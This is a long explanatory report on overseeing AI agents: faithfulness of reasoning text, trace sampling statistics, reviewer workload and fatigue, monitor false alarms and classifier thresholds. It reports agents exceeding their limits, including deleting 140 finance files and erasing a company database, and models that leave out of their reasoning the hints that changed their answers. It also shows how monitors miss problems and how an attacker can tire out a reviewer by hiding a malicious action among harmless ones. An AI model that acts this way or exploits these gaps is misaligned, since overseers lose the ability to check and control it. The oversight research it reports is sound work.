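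This evidence conflicts with the hint experiments less than it appears to, because METR applied a looser standard. Suppose a clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 × 2", and a model works through the sum in its reasoning text without mentioning where the numbers came from. Chen and colleagues would count that as unfaithful, while METR would accept it because the steps are visible. A reviewer of such a trace could follow the arithmetic without learning that it came from the clue. Under the strict standard, the models METR tested were not reliably faithful on complex clues either.

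METR acknowledges that its set-up was artificial. It told the models to use the clues, and it used different prompts in the runs with and without them, which may have made the two kinds of run easier to tell apart. The reader was also an AI model, and people miss obvious errors in traces. METR expects reasoning text to be a poor guide to simple behaviour, such as considering a protected characteristic when judging a CV. A bank's reviewer who has to decide whether an agent discriminated against a client is looking for this kind of behaviour.

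The argument also depends on how much a model can do without writing, which has changed since 2025. The UK AI Security Institute estimated the length of competition maths problem, measured in human working time, that a model can solve half the time without writing out its reasoning. The estimate was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate its result, and the institute did not test whether the model evades monitors. Still, if the estimate is roughly right, METR's reassurance covers fewer tasks for Astra than it did for the models METR tested. Experts quoted by Fortune (2026) fear that later designs will write down even less of their reasoning.

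### Stated reasons and recorded actions

A reviewer can therefore learn more from an admission in the reasoning text than from its absence. Take the 29 percent of hinted answers that changed in Young's runs, and assume that a model never acknowledges a hint that had no effect. If *a* is the faithfulness rate, the chance that a hint changed the answer when the reasoning text doesn't mention it is:

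0.29 × (1 − *a*) ÷ [0.29 × (1 − *a*) + 0.71]

Suppose traces mention a planted hint 90 percent of the time when it influenced the agent. A trace that doesn't mention the hint then lowers the chance that it had an influence from 29 percent to about 4 percent. If traces mention it only 40 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 20 percent. In real use the influences aren't planted and their frequency is unknown, but the same reasoning applies to any trace that gives an innocent explanation.

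Tool calls and their results are firmer evidence than what the agent writes, provided that the log is complete and unaltered. Step 6 of the finance-folder trace shows that 140 files are gone, whatever the agent wrote about them. Interpreting the action is harder. OpenAI's evaluations indicate that many highly destructive actions are recognisable without any reasoning text, but that subtle misconduct can look like an honest mistake. If an agent does badly on a task, its actions alone may not show whether it was unable to do better or failed on purpose.

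One way to use both the agent's own text and outside results as evidence is to assess them separately. The method of Vineis and colleagues splits the user's goal into requirements and asks at every step whether the agent acts as if it has met each one, whether the agent's own text supports that, and whether an outside result supports it. Four of the eight possible combinations of yes-or-no answers count as mismatches. When only the agent's own text supports a requirement, the method labels it "self grounded" and treats behaviour and evidence as consistent. In the finance folder, the claim that the files were old exports would probably get this label, since the agent inferred it from their age and no tool confirmed it. A reviewer would do better to treat the label as a reason to check the claim.

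When the reason matters, a reviewer can use the logic of the hint test. The office manager could restore the files to a test copy of the folder and run the agent several times with the subfolder's original name and several times with a neutral one, since agents vary from run to run. If the agent usually deleted the files under the original name and usually spared them under the neutral one, the manager would have good evidence that the name mattered, even though the reasoning text mentioned only the files' age.

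## How many traces to sample and how many hours that takes

Organisations that run thousands of agents a day cannot review every trace, so people read a sample, usually along with some of the traces that a monitor flags. The size of a useful sample depends mainly on how rare the problem is and how often reviewers recognise it. The total number of traces matters much less, but it affects the number of alerts and therefore the hours of work.

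### The chance of finding a rare problem

Suppose a share *p* of all traces contains a problem, and a reviewer picks *n* traces at random. Each trace is free of the problem with probability 1 − *p*. If the traces are independent of one another, all *n* are free of it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that the sample contains at least one problem is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If one trace in 1,000 is bad, a sample of 100 has only about a 10 percent chance of including a bad one. To find the sample size for a chosen level of confidence *C*, solve for *n*:

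n = ln(1 − C) ÷ ln(1 − p)

If a problem occurs in 0.1 percent of traces, a reviewer needs to sample 2,995 traces, or about 3,000, to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once (ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2).

| Base rate | 50% confidence | 90% confidence | 95% confidence | 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 69 | 230 | 299 | 459 |
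| 0.1% | 693 | 2,302 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The rule of three, a shortcut, gives nearly the same answer. Since ln(0.05) is close to −3, and ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *n* is about 3 ÷ *p*. Conversely, if a sample of *n* traces contains no problems, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for the base rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. A sample of 3,000 traces with no problems is thus compatible with a base rate of up to 0.1 percent, or 100 bad traces per 100,000. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who had never seen a particular complication, provided they had treated more than 30 patients.

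All of this assumes a reviewer who recognises every problem. If the reviewer's detection rate is *d*, the chance of finding at least one problem falls to 1 − (1 − *dp*)ⁿ. A reviewer who catches half of the problems they read needs twice as many traces, about 6,000, for the same 95 percent confidence. That rate is realistic, since participants in the last Magentic-UI study caught 54 percent of the agent's wrong answers. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly warns that readers of reports of "zero events" should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

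Doubling the sample makes up for a reviewer who misses problems at random, but doesn't help with a kind of problem the reviewer can never recognize. Someone who doesn't know that the accounting program needs an old table of rates could read 6,000 traces like the one from the finance folder and approve them all.

A sample that gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one problem can still miss nearly all of them. If 100 of 100,000 traces are bad, a random sample of 3,000 contains three of the bad ones on average, and a reviewer who recognises half of those will find one or two.

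The required sample size hardly grows with traffic. At the same base rate, a company with ten million traces needs a sample of 3,000, just like a company with 100,000. Slightly fewer will do when the sample is a large part of the total. But at a base rate of 0.1 percent, the larger company has 10,000 bad traces, and its sample still contains only about three of them.

### What to count as one item

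An organisation can sample single actions, whole runs, all the work of one agent over a month, or the combined work of a group of agents. Single actions are quick to read, but actions within a run are not independent because they share instructions and build on the same earlier mistakes. In the finance folder example, the agent's assumption about old files at step 4 led directly to the deletion at step 6.

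Consider a reviewer who reads 3,000 actions, 30 from each of 100 runs, and finds nothing wrong. If a problem in a run always affects every action in it, the reviewer has effectively checked 100 cases, and the rule of three limits the base rate only to 3 percent. Most real problems affect some of a run's actions, so the truth lies somewhere between 100 and 3,000 cases. Statisticians approximate it with this formula:

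effective sample size = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here *m* is the number of actions from each run, and *r* is the correlation between actions in the same run, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). With *m* = 30 and an assumed *r* of 0.2, the 3,000 actions provide as much information as about 441 independent ones, and the upper limit on the base rate is about 0.7 percent.

The reviewer could avoid the overlap by taking one action from each of 3,000 runs, but would then lose the context needed to judge each action. Auditors of US public companies have a rule for a similar situation. *AS 2315*, a sampling standard from their regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), requires them to treat two or more controls as a single procedure if the controls affect a risk only in combination. An agent's actions can likewise look harmless individually but cause harm together, so a whole run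 is usually the better unit to sample.

Even separate runs may fail for the same reason. If someone introduces a faulty instruction template on a Tuesday, every run that uses it may go wrong. A sample of only Monday's runs would miss the fault, and a sample of only Wednesday's would overstate how common it was that week. Spreading the sample across days, teams and versions of the agent reduces both risks.

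Larger units suit some purposes. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes that auditors question AI developers' staff about work that agents did for them. Its unit is a "contribution", defined by the purpose and effect of the work, whatever its size. One contribution, such as an experiment and its conclusions, may include hundreds of agent runs. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, points out that failures can arise from interactions between agents that belong to different organisations. A reviewer who samples one agent's traces might find nothing unusual in any of them, and might have no access to the other agents' traces.

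### Choosing which traces to read

In simple random sampling, every trace has the same chance of selection, so a reviewer can estimate the base rate of bad traces from their share of the sample. A reviewer who clicks on traces here and there in a list, which auditors call haphazard selection, may favour short or recent ones without noticing, and this could skew the estimate. Christensen, Elder and Glover (2015), in *Insights into Large Audit Firm Sampling Policies*, surveyed six large audit firms and found that five allowed haphazard selection when testing a client's controls. Only one of the five required a larger sample to compensate, despite some evidence that auditors struggle to choose without bias.

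Stratified sampling divides the traces into groups and takes a random sample from each. Suppose 5,000 of a company's 100,000 traces involve payments or deletions, and 50 of these are bad. The other 95,000 contain another 50 bad traces. A simple random sample of 3,000 would contain about three bad traces. If the company instead reads 2,000 traces from the small group and 1,000 from the large one, it can expect to find about 20 bad traces in the small group and usually one or none in the large one.

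To estimate the overall rate of bad traces, the company then has to weight each group's rate by that group's share of all traces. If it pooled the 3,000 traces instead, it would get a rate of about 0.7 percent, nearly seven times the true rate of 0.1 percent, because high-risk traces are overrepresented in the sample.

Risk-based sampling goes further and selects individual traces that show warning signs. Bodkin and colleagues recommend choosing contributions that are important or novel, or that show signs of having received little human attention. They consider such cues important for finding problems early when failure rates are low. They also recommend drawing some audits from a random or stratified sample and reporting those results separately, so that an organisation can follow trends. A rise in bad traces among the suspicious ones may only mean that auditors have become better at choosing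 them.

Under the PCAOB standard, auditors should examine every item for which they are unwilling to accept sampling risk, such as one that could exceed the tolerable error on its own, and sample from the rest. A company could likewise read every trace in which an agent deleted a production database or sent a large payment.

Srikumar and Nguyen draw a comparison with network security, where companies learned to concentrate on high-risk systems and to log, for example, one in every 1,000 packets. At that rate, a company with 100,000 traces would read 100 and have about a 10 percent chance of seeing a problem that affects one trace in 1,000. Sampling this lightly can measure common patterns in heavy traffic but is a poor way to find rare events.

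Both stratified and risk-based sampling depend on knowing where the risks are. Most schemes would probably count a request to clear old export files from a shared folder as low-risk, so the finance-folder trace would have had a small chance of being selected. This is another reason to keep reading some ordinary traces at random.

The list a reviewer samples from also matters. The PCAOB standard notes that auditors cannot discover missing transactions by sampling the recorded ones. To find unrecorded sales, they can start from shipping documents and check whether each shipment appears in the accounts. A trace reviewer can likewise start from deleted files or completed bank transfers and look for the trace that explains each one. A deletion without a trace indicates a gap in the log that no sample of traces would reveal.

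### Estimating what a monitor misses

Many organisations use a monitor to select traces for human review. Suppose a monitor checks 100,000 traces and flags 1,000, and reviewers then read random samples of 200 flagged and 300 unflagged traces.

| Group | Traces | Read | Bad among those read | Estimated total of bad traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 100 |
| Unflagged | 99,000 | 300 | 1 | 330 |

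The first estimate is 20 ÷ 200 × 1,000 = 100, and the second is 1 ÷ 300 × 99,000 = 330. On these figures, the monitor caught about 100 of 430 bad traces, a detection rate of 23 percent.

The second estimate is very uncertain because it depends on a single trace. If the reviewers had picked two bad traces, the estimate would be 660. If they had picked none, it would be zero, though by the rule of three there could still be up to 990. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for one bad trace in 300 runs from about 0.008 to 1.8 percent, or about 8 to 1,800 of the 99,000 traces. Even if the figure of 100 for the flagged group were exact, the monitor's detection rate could be anywhere from 5 to 92 percent.

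The reviewers would need to find roughly 15 bad traces to narrow the interval to about 50 percent either side of the estimate. At a rate of one bad trace in 300, they would have to read about 4,600 unflagged traces. The estimates also include only the problems that the reviewers recognised. If they caught half of the problems in each group, the true totals would be about 200 and 660.

Despite this uncertainty, only the 300 unflagged traces in the example give any information about the monitor's misses. The flagged traces show that its precision is about 10 percent, but they would look the same whether the other 99,000 traces contained no problems or 5,000. If a team that reads only alerts makes the monitor less sensitive, it may wrongly conclude that the monitor has improved. A smaller share of the alerts will be false, but the team will not notice if the monitor now misses more real problems.

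### Sampling in auditing, manufacturing and medicine

Financial auditors also project from a sample to the whole. In an example in the PCAOB standard, an auditor examines 50 of 1,000 items, finds overstatements of $3,000 and projects an error of $60,000 for the full set. But a respondent told Christensen and colleagues that teams sometimes fail to project an error because it looks small in the sample. One firm prohibits teams from treating an error as a one-off, while another lets them do so without consulting anyone outside the team. A trace reviewer who dismisses the single bad trace in the example above as a fluke ignores the only sign of about 330 others.

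When the six firms test a client's internal controls, such as a manager's approval of each payment, their usual settings produce samples of only 22 to 59 items if they expect no failures. These sizes follow from the formula above. A sample of 22 gives 90 percent confidence of finding at least one failure if the failure rate is 10 percent, and a sample of 59 gives 95 percent confidence if the rate is 5 percent.

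Auditors can accept such high failure rates because a control failure often does no damage. A payment without a recorded approval, for example, may still be proper. Auditors also combine the sample with other evidence about the accounts. An agent that erases a database once in 1,000 runs is much more serious, and a sample of 59 traces has less than a 6 percent chance of including such a run. A company that used the auditors' sample size but couldn't tolerate as many errors would have very little protection.

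When auditors find a failure, they can test more items, look for another control that covers the same risk, or conclude that the control doesn't work and examine the accounts more closely. Two firms in the survey allow a team to double the sample and accept the control if no more failures appear. Another firm rarely expands its samples because it expects to find more failures. Its reasoning also applies to traces, because the first bad trace in a small sample is more likely to come from a common problem than a rare one.

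The PCAOB standard also covers nonsampling risk, the risk that an auditor examines every item and still overlooks an error. The wording in force until 15 December 2026 states that good planning, supervision and professional conduct can make this risk negligible. The user studies of agent traces provide no evidence that the same is true for trace reviewers.

Manufacturers use acceptance sampling, in which a buyer inspects a random sample from each batch of goods and rejects the batch if the sample contains too many defects. A buyer who inspects 59 items and rejects the batch if any are defective will accept a batch with 5 percent defects about 5 percent of the time, one with 1 percent defects about 55 percent of the time, and one with 0.1 percent defects about 94 percent of the time. A company can't send back agent runs that have already finished, but it can try a new version of an agent on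 a limited amount of work and release it more widely only after a sample of those runs passes.

In radiology peer review, a second radiologist rereads scans that a colleague has already interpreted. The same method can be used to estimate how many problems reviewers miss in traces. Suppose two reviewers read the same 500 traces separately. The first finds 12 problems, the second finds 10, and 6 appear on both lists. The first reviewer caught 6 of the second's 10, which suggests a detection rate of 60 percent and a true total of about 20 (12 ÷ 0.6). Together they found 16, so they probably both missed about 4. The calculation assumes that the reviewers miss problems independently. If both overlook the same difficult cases, the true total is higher.

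Sampling norms for AI agents are not yet as settled as the auditors'. Srikumar and Nguyen advise companies to monitor high-stakes agents more heavily but don't suggest what share of traces people should read. Bodkin and colleagues leave auditors to work within a budget and give the example of 17 audits every three months, which would give a 99 percent chance of finding at least one failure if staff would fail 25 percent of all audits. They also note that US bank regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their 2026 revision of guidance on managing model risk because it was too new and changing too fast. An organisation therefore has to work out its own sampling rate from the rarest problem it wants to find, how confident it wants to be of finding it, and how often its reviewers detect such problems.

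### How many hours the reading takes

The time required for sampling and alerts together is:

hours = (traces × share read × minutes per trace + alerts × minutes per alert) ÷ 60

A hypothetical company has 100,000 traces and 1,000 alerts a month. Reviewers spend 10 minutes on each sampled trace and 15 minutes on each alert, and each reviewer can spend 100 hours a month reading. The last column leaves out time for meetings, holidays and training.

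| Traces sampled | Hours for sampling | Hours for alerts | Total hours | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (1%) | 167 | 250 | 417 | about 4 |
| 6,000 (6%) | 1,000 | 250 | 1,250 | about 13 |
| 100,000 (100%) | 16,667 | 250 | 16,917 | about 169 |

Ten minutes per trace is an assumption, but probably not an overestimate, since Magentic-UI users took between six and a half and nine minutes on average to judge short everyday tasks.

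Long traces take far more time. If a person reads 240 words a minute, the 7,230-word log about the birthplaces of US presidents would take 30 minutes. If four tokens make about three words, a million-token trace contains about 750,000 words and would take about 52 hours, more than a full working week. Commands and error messages are probably slower to read than ordinary prose.

Few reviewers would read such a trace word for word. OpenAI's 97-second session would take about 13 hours to read in full, but the part the models wrote would take only about eight minutes. A display that removes repeated text could save most of the extra time. But the rest of the input includes tool call results, which are often the best evidence of what happened.

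Skimming saves time but lowers the detection rate. The chance of finding rare problems depends on the number of traces read multiplied by the detection rate. In 100 hours, a reviewer can read 600 traces at ten minutes each or 1,200 at five. If the faster pace lowers the detection rate from 50 to 30 percent, the product rises from 300 to 360, and skimming is worthwhile. If the rate falls to 20 percent, the product drops to 240, and the slower pace is better. An organisation has to measure detection at different speeds to find out which case applies.

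If the company's traffic increases tenfold, it can still review a random sample of 6,000 traces and have the same chance of finding a given type of problem. But the time needed to review alerts will increase tenfold, from 250 hours to 2,500, unless the company changes the monitor or reads only some of the alerts. Most of those hours may be spent on false alarms.

### How a backlog forms

Delays begin well before the workload reaches the reviewers' capacity. Alerts arrive unevenly, and a reviewer cannot save the spare time of a quiet morning for a busy afternoon. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, with random arrivals and highly variable handling times, the average time from an alert's arrival to its resolution is:

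average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

For a reviewer who can handle 20 alerts a day, the formula gives these results:

| Alerts per day | Share of capacity | Average time to resolve an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 0.1 working days |
| 16 | 80% | 0.25 working days |
| 18 | 90% | 0.5 working days |
| 19 | 95% | 1 working day |
| 19.8 | 99% | 5 working days |

The backlog keeps growing when alerts arrive faster than reviewers can handle them. If reviewers can handle 20 alerts a day but receive 24, the backlog grows by four a day and reaches 80 after 20 working days. A new alert then waits four working days for review. Clearing the backlog requires extra staff, fewer alerts or less care over each one.

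The most detailed field evidence of such a squeeze comes from code review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. Pull requests are proposed changes to code that colleagues normally review before merging them into the main version. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double the engineers' output, measured in merged pull requests, within a year.

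By April 2026, the company's developers were producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people were reviewing them, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The median pull request had also grown from 35 to 61 lines.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
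| an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The percentages don't show how much the volume grew. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were about 310 in April 2026. If the table's figures apply to those two dates, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The number with a written human comment also rose, from 39 to about 65, so people did more substantive reviewing in total. But the median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, and most of the additional reviews were approvals without any comment.

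A backlog did form. The 90th-percentile time from the first piece of work on a pull request to a final decision peaked at about 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. For pull requests that received a written human comment, it rose from about 63 hours before the increase in volume to a peak of about 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. The overall delay shrank because more code bypassed careful human review, so a manager who watched only the average waiting time could have wrongly concluded that the reviewers had caught up.

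This decline in human review did not lead to an obvious fall in quality. Developers did not undo a larger share of accepted changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. This supports the company's approach and suggests that people had previously reviewed many changes that did not need it. But He and colleagues caution that these measures miss hidden defects, security incidents and code that becomes hard to maintain. They studied a single company with generous AI budgets, and reviewing finished code is a different task from reading a trace.

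Open-source projects show a similar pattern. Bodkin and colleagues examined AI-related code from 224 organisations and found that the median regular contributor submitted 183 percent more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Over the same period, human comments per 1,000 lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use and to 46 percent for the rest. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on 2.8 times as much code, the rate would fall to about 35 percent, so much of the decline could be because reviewers had no more attention to give. The comparison is rough because the code and comment figures cover different groups of contributors.

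The share of changes that a person reviewed held up better, at about 80 percent for changes without signs of AI use. For 42 accounts that submitted changes on an industrial scale, the share fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent. Some of that fall reflects a change in which projects were in the data, since the typical share for these accounts was about 40 percent among projects that were active throughout.

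Companies often respond by having an AI model do some of the reading. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of software developers, describes this as a necessity for many who struggled with the volume. It found no evidence that AI review eliminates the difficulty, though its correlations cannot establish causation.

### Treating attention as a limited supply

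The staffing formula assumes that a reviewer's hundredth alert of the day gets the same care as the first. Turan (2026) drops this assumption in *Oversight Has a Capacity* and asks how many actions a system should send to a reviewer whose reliability falls as they review more. Turan simulated permission prompts for a coding agent, using 125 actions, most of them deliberately difficult, that Turan had labelled as safe, needing approval or forbidden. An automated guard that combined fixed rules with an AI model scored each action for risk from 0 to 100. Actions below a chosen threshold ran automatically, and the rest went to a simulated reviewer.

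The simulated reviewer makes no mistakes up to a capacity *K* and then gets steadily worse:

reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews so far − K), but never below 0.2

For example, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every dangerous action up to the 25th review, half at the 50th, and one in five from the 65th onwards.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
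|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In all three cases, letting the guard approve about a third of the actions on its own was safer than sending every action to the reviewer. If the guard approves more than that, it lets through more dangerous actions, and if it approves fewer, the reviewer is worn out by the time the dangerous ones arrive.

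An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If the reviewer has a capacity of 25 reviews and the guard sends 88 percent of routine actions for review, 50 harmless actions produce 44 reviews before the malicious one, which the reviewer then approves 40 percent of the time. If the guard sends only 26 percent of routine actions, the reviewer stays reliable until the attacker has added about 100 harmless actions.

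Turan states that these results come from a model, with no human participants. The model assumes that reviewers become less reliable as they tire, and if a simulated reviewer tires quickly enough, sending them fewer actions must help. The formula also leaves out rest. The best share of actions to send for review could be 64 percent, 95 percent or all of them, depending on how quickly real reviewers tire.

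In the same paper, Turan had an AI model label the same 125 actions in the role of three different reviewers. The "cautious" reviewer considered 45 of them safe, and the "pragmatic" one 87. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. If people differ as much as these simulated reviewers did, any estimate of bad traces, such as the figure of 330, depends on who reviewed the traces as well as which ones were sampled, and a company needs to agree on what counts as bad before comparing one month's figure with the next.

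In the model, results also depend heavily on staffing. Five reviewers with a capacity of 25 actions each could review all 125 without tiring, and by Turan's formula they would catch every dangerous one. Turan acknowledges that real reviewers make mistakes even when fresh, so a larger team would still miss some.

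## Why most alerts are false when misconduct is rare

When misconduct is rare, a monitor that makes few mistakes can still send reviewers almost nothing but false alarms. Suppose a company's agents produce a million traces a day, and 100 of them contain misconduct. The monitor catches 90 percent of those 100 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
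| Bad | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Harmless | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,089 | 989,911 | 1,000,000 |

Only 90 of the 10,089 alerts are real, a precision of 0.9 percent. At five minutes per alert, reading one day's alerts takes about 840 hours, or 168 people reading for five hours each. If the company cuts the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent, the reading time falls to about 91 hours and precision rises to 8 percent, which still leaves eleven of every twelve alerts false.

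The general formula is a form of Bayes' rule. If *b* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-positive rate:

precision = b × d ÷ [b × d + (1 − b) × f]

The numerator is the share of all traces that are bad and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are harmless and flagged. When *b* is tiny, the false-positive rate affects precision far more than the detection rate does. Catching all 100 bad traces would raise precision only from 0.89 to 0.99 percent. With detection unchanged, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about one in 11,000 for half of the alerts to be real.

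This argument comes from computer security, where Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied it to software that searches a network's logs for intruders. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers wrote a million log records and suffered two intrusions a day, with each intrusion affecting about ten records. Grouping the records by ten gives 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. If the software caught both and wrongly flagged about one in 100,000 harmless events, two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the office's security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day, and only about 2 percent of all alarms would be real. Axelsson concluded that designers should compare false alarms with the number of intrusions they expect, since even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms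 than real ones.

Precision therefore varies enormously with the base rate, even when the monitor stays the same.

| Base rate | Precision if 1% of harmless traces are flagged | Precision if 0.1% are flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 8% | 47% |
| 0.01% | 0.9% | 8% |

### What a mostly false queue is worth

A monitor with low precision can still be useful. In the example, an alert raises the chance that a trace is bad from 0.01 percent to 0.9 percent. Reviewers who read all 10,089 flagged traces can find 90 bad ones, whereas the same number of randomly chosen traces would contain about one. The company spends a little over nine hours of reading on each real problem, or one hour with the lower false-positive rate. Nine hours of reading is worthwhile if the problem is an agent that is about to erase a customer database.

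That figure depends on reviewers making no mistakes and staying alert through thousands of false alarms. Reviewers who caught 54 percent of the bad traces and rejected 8 percent of the harmless ones, roughly the rates in the last Magentic-UI study with the old interface, would escalate about 49 bad traces and 800 harmless ones. About 94 percent of their escalations would still be false.

One remedy is to focus monitoring on work where problems are more common. In the earlier sampling example, 50 of the 5,000 traces that involved payments or deletions were bad, as were 50 of the other 95,000. A monitor that catches 90 percent of bad traces and wrongly flags 1 percent of good ones would raise 45 true and about 50 false alerts in the small group, compared with 45 true and about 950 false alerts in the large group. A company could read every alert from the small group and a sample of those from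 the large one.

Another option is to stop treating each alert as a reason to act. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* notes that acting on every signal is costly when hackers are rare, while ignoring signals defeats the purpose of the system, and proposes policies based on waiting times. A company might, for example, wait for a second alert about the same agent. If the two alerts were independent, the chance of a real problem in the million-trace example would rise from 0.9 percent to about 45 percent. They rarely are, since whatever caused the first false alert will probably cause another. Waiting is also a poor policy for irreversible actions, which can happen quickly, as when an agent erased PocketOS's database in nine seconds.

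### Why test scores look better

Researchers who test monitors need many examples of misconduct, so they build test sets in which it is common. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested monitors on about 6,200 synthetic traces. Some showed a user splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking requests, and others showed an agent obeying malicious instructions hidden in content such as an email. The researchers avoided the F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate, because it changes with the share of harmful traces in the test. Instead, they reported each monitor's detection rate at a false-positive rate of at most 10 percent.

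One of their monitors caught 94 percent of the split-up tasks within that limit. With the same detection rate and a 10 percent false-positive rate, the company with a million traces a day would get 94 true alerts and nearly 100,000 false ones. The limit is useful for comparing monitors but far too loose for a company of that size. The researchers note that companies can practically stop or escalate only a small fraction of harmless traffic.

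False alarms are common even in tests. *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) examined 510 alarms from four combinations of monitor and test collection. In each combination, between 39 and 58 percent of the alarms were about safe runs. The share would be higher in ordinary work if unsafe runs were rarer there. True and false alarms often got similar risk scores, so no cut-off separated them cleanly. Without changing the monitor, the researchers trained a separate model to rank alarms by how likely they were to be false. When reviewers could check only 5 percent of the alarms, this model found a third more false ones than the best existing method. The ranking helps a team clear its queue, but a reviewer with little time would do better to start with the alarms least likely to be false.

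### Setting the threshold

Most monitors give each trace a risk score and raise an alert when the score reaches a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad traces but also flags more harmless ones. Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen bad trace scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that AUC averages over many thresholds that nobody would use. A company with a million traces a day cares only about thresholds with very few false positives, and two monitors with the same AUC can perform very differently at those thresholds.

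The paper recommends setting a limit on false alarms and then choosing the threshold that catches the most misconduct within it. A company can base the limit on its reviewers' available time. If reviewers have 50 hours a day in total and spend five minutes on each alert, they can read 600 alerts. If 90 of those are real, 510 can be false, which means a false-positive rate of about 0.05 percent. Even when the overall rate is within the limit, most of the false alarms may concern one department if its agents do unusual but legitimate work, and the paper notes that a company may want a separate limit for each group.

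A company can ease the trade-off by using two filters, a quick, strict one followed by a slower, more careful one. Anthropic described such a design in its March 2026 account of auto mode. Read-only actions and edits to files inside the project go ahead without a check. For everything else, an AI model first answers only yes or no, with instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it flags the action, the model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before deciding. Most actions pass the first filter, so the system uses the slower reasoning only on those that don't.

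To calculate precision, the lower half of this table assumes that 100 of every million actions go beyond what the user wanted.

| | Quick filter alone | Both filters |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Unwanted actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Unwanted actions blocked, of 100 | 93 | 83 |
| Harmless actions blocked, of 999,900 | about 85,000 | about 4,000 |
| Precision | 0.1% | 2% |

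On these assumptions, the second filter lets through about 81,000 more harmless actions and ten more unwanted ones. The actions it releases are hardly riskier than actions in general, since about one in 7,800 is unwanted, compared with one in 10,000 overall. This is a good trade-off if the rates are right, but the miss rates are only rough estimates. On 1,000 artificial attempts to send confidential data out of a company, the second filter raised the miss rate from 1.8 to 5.7 percent.

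In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented, so a different threshold would not fix them. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request) has not asked the agent to overwrite the code's shared history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks. A variant that was given only the agent's tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

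Anthropic calls the classifier's 17 percent miss rate a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise turn off all checks, but arguably a step back for people who carefully approve each action. Perhaps few people are that careful, since the classifier caught far more dangerous commands than paid testers did in a study Anthropic published in August 2026.

### How small error rates add up

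A false-positive rate of 0.4 percent per action sounds negligible, but an agent may take hundreds of actions in one run. If errors are independent, the formula for finding a rare problem in a sample also gives the chance of at least one false alarm in a run of *k* harmless actions:

1 − (1 − 0.004)ᵏ

The chance that a harmless run triggers at least one alert is about 8 percent for 20 actions, 55 percent for 200, and 98 percent for 1,000. A company that opens a case whenever any action triggers an alert would investigate more than half of its harmless 200-action runs. The monitor's error rate per action would look excellent in a report, but the error rate per run that reviewers face would be more than 100 times higher.

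Like the actions themselves, errors within a run are probably not independent. If an agent keeps uploading files to a company server that the monitor doesn't recognise, one run may produce ten false alarms and the next nine runs none. Such clustering leaves the total number of false alarms unchanged but concentrates them in fewer runs. At Gusto, a payroll software company, about 10 percent of sessions included a blocked action, according to Anthropic. If errors were independent and affected 0.4 percent of harmless actions, false alarms alone would produce that figure in sessions of about 26 harmless actions. The Gusto figure also includes correct blocks, so it cannot confirm the error rate, but it suggests that the 55 percent estimate applies to long runs rather than typical sessions.

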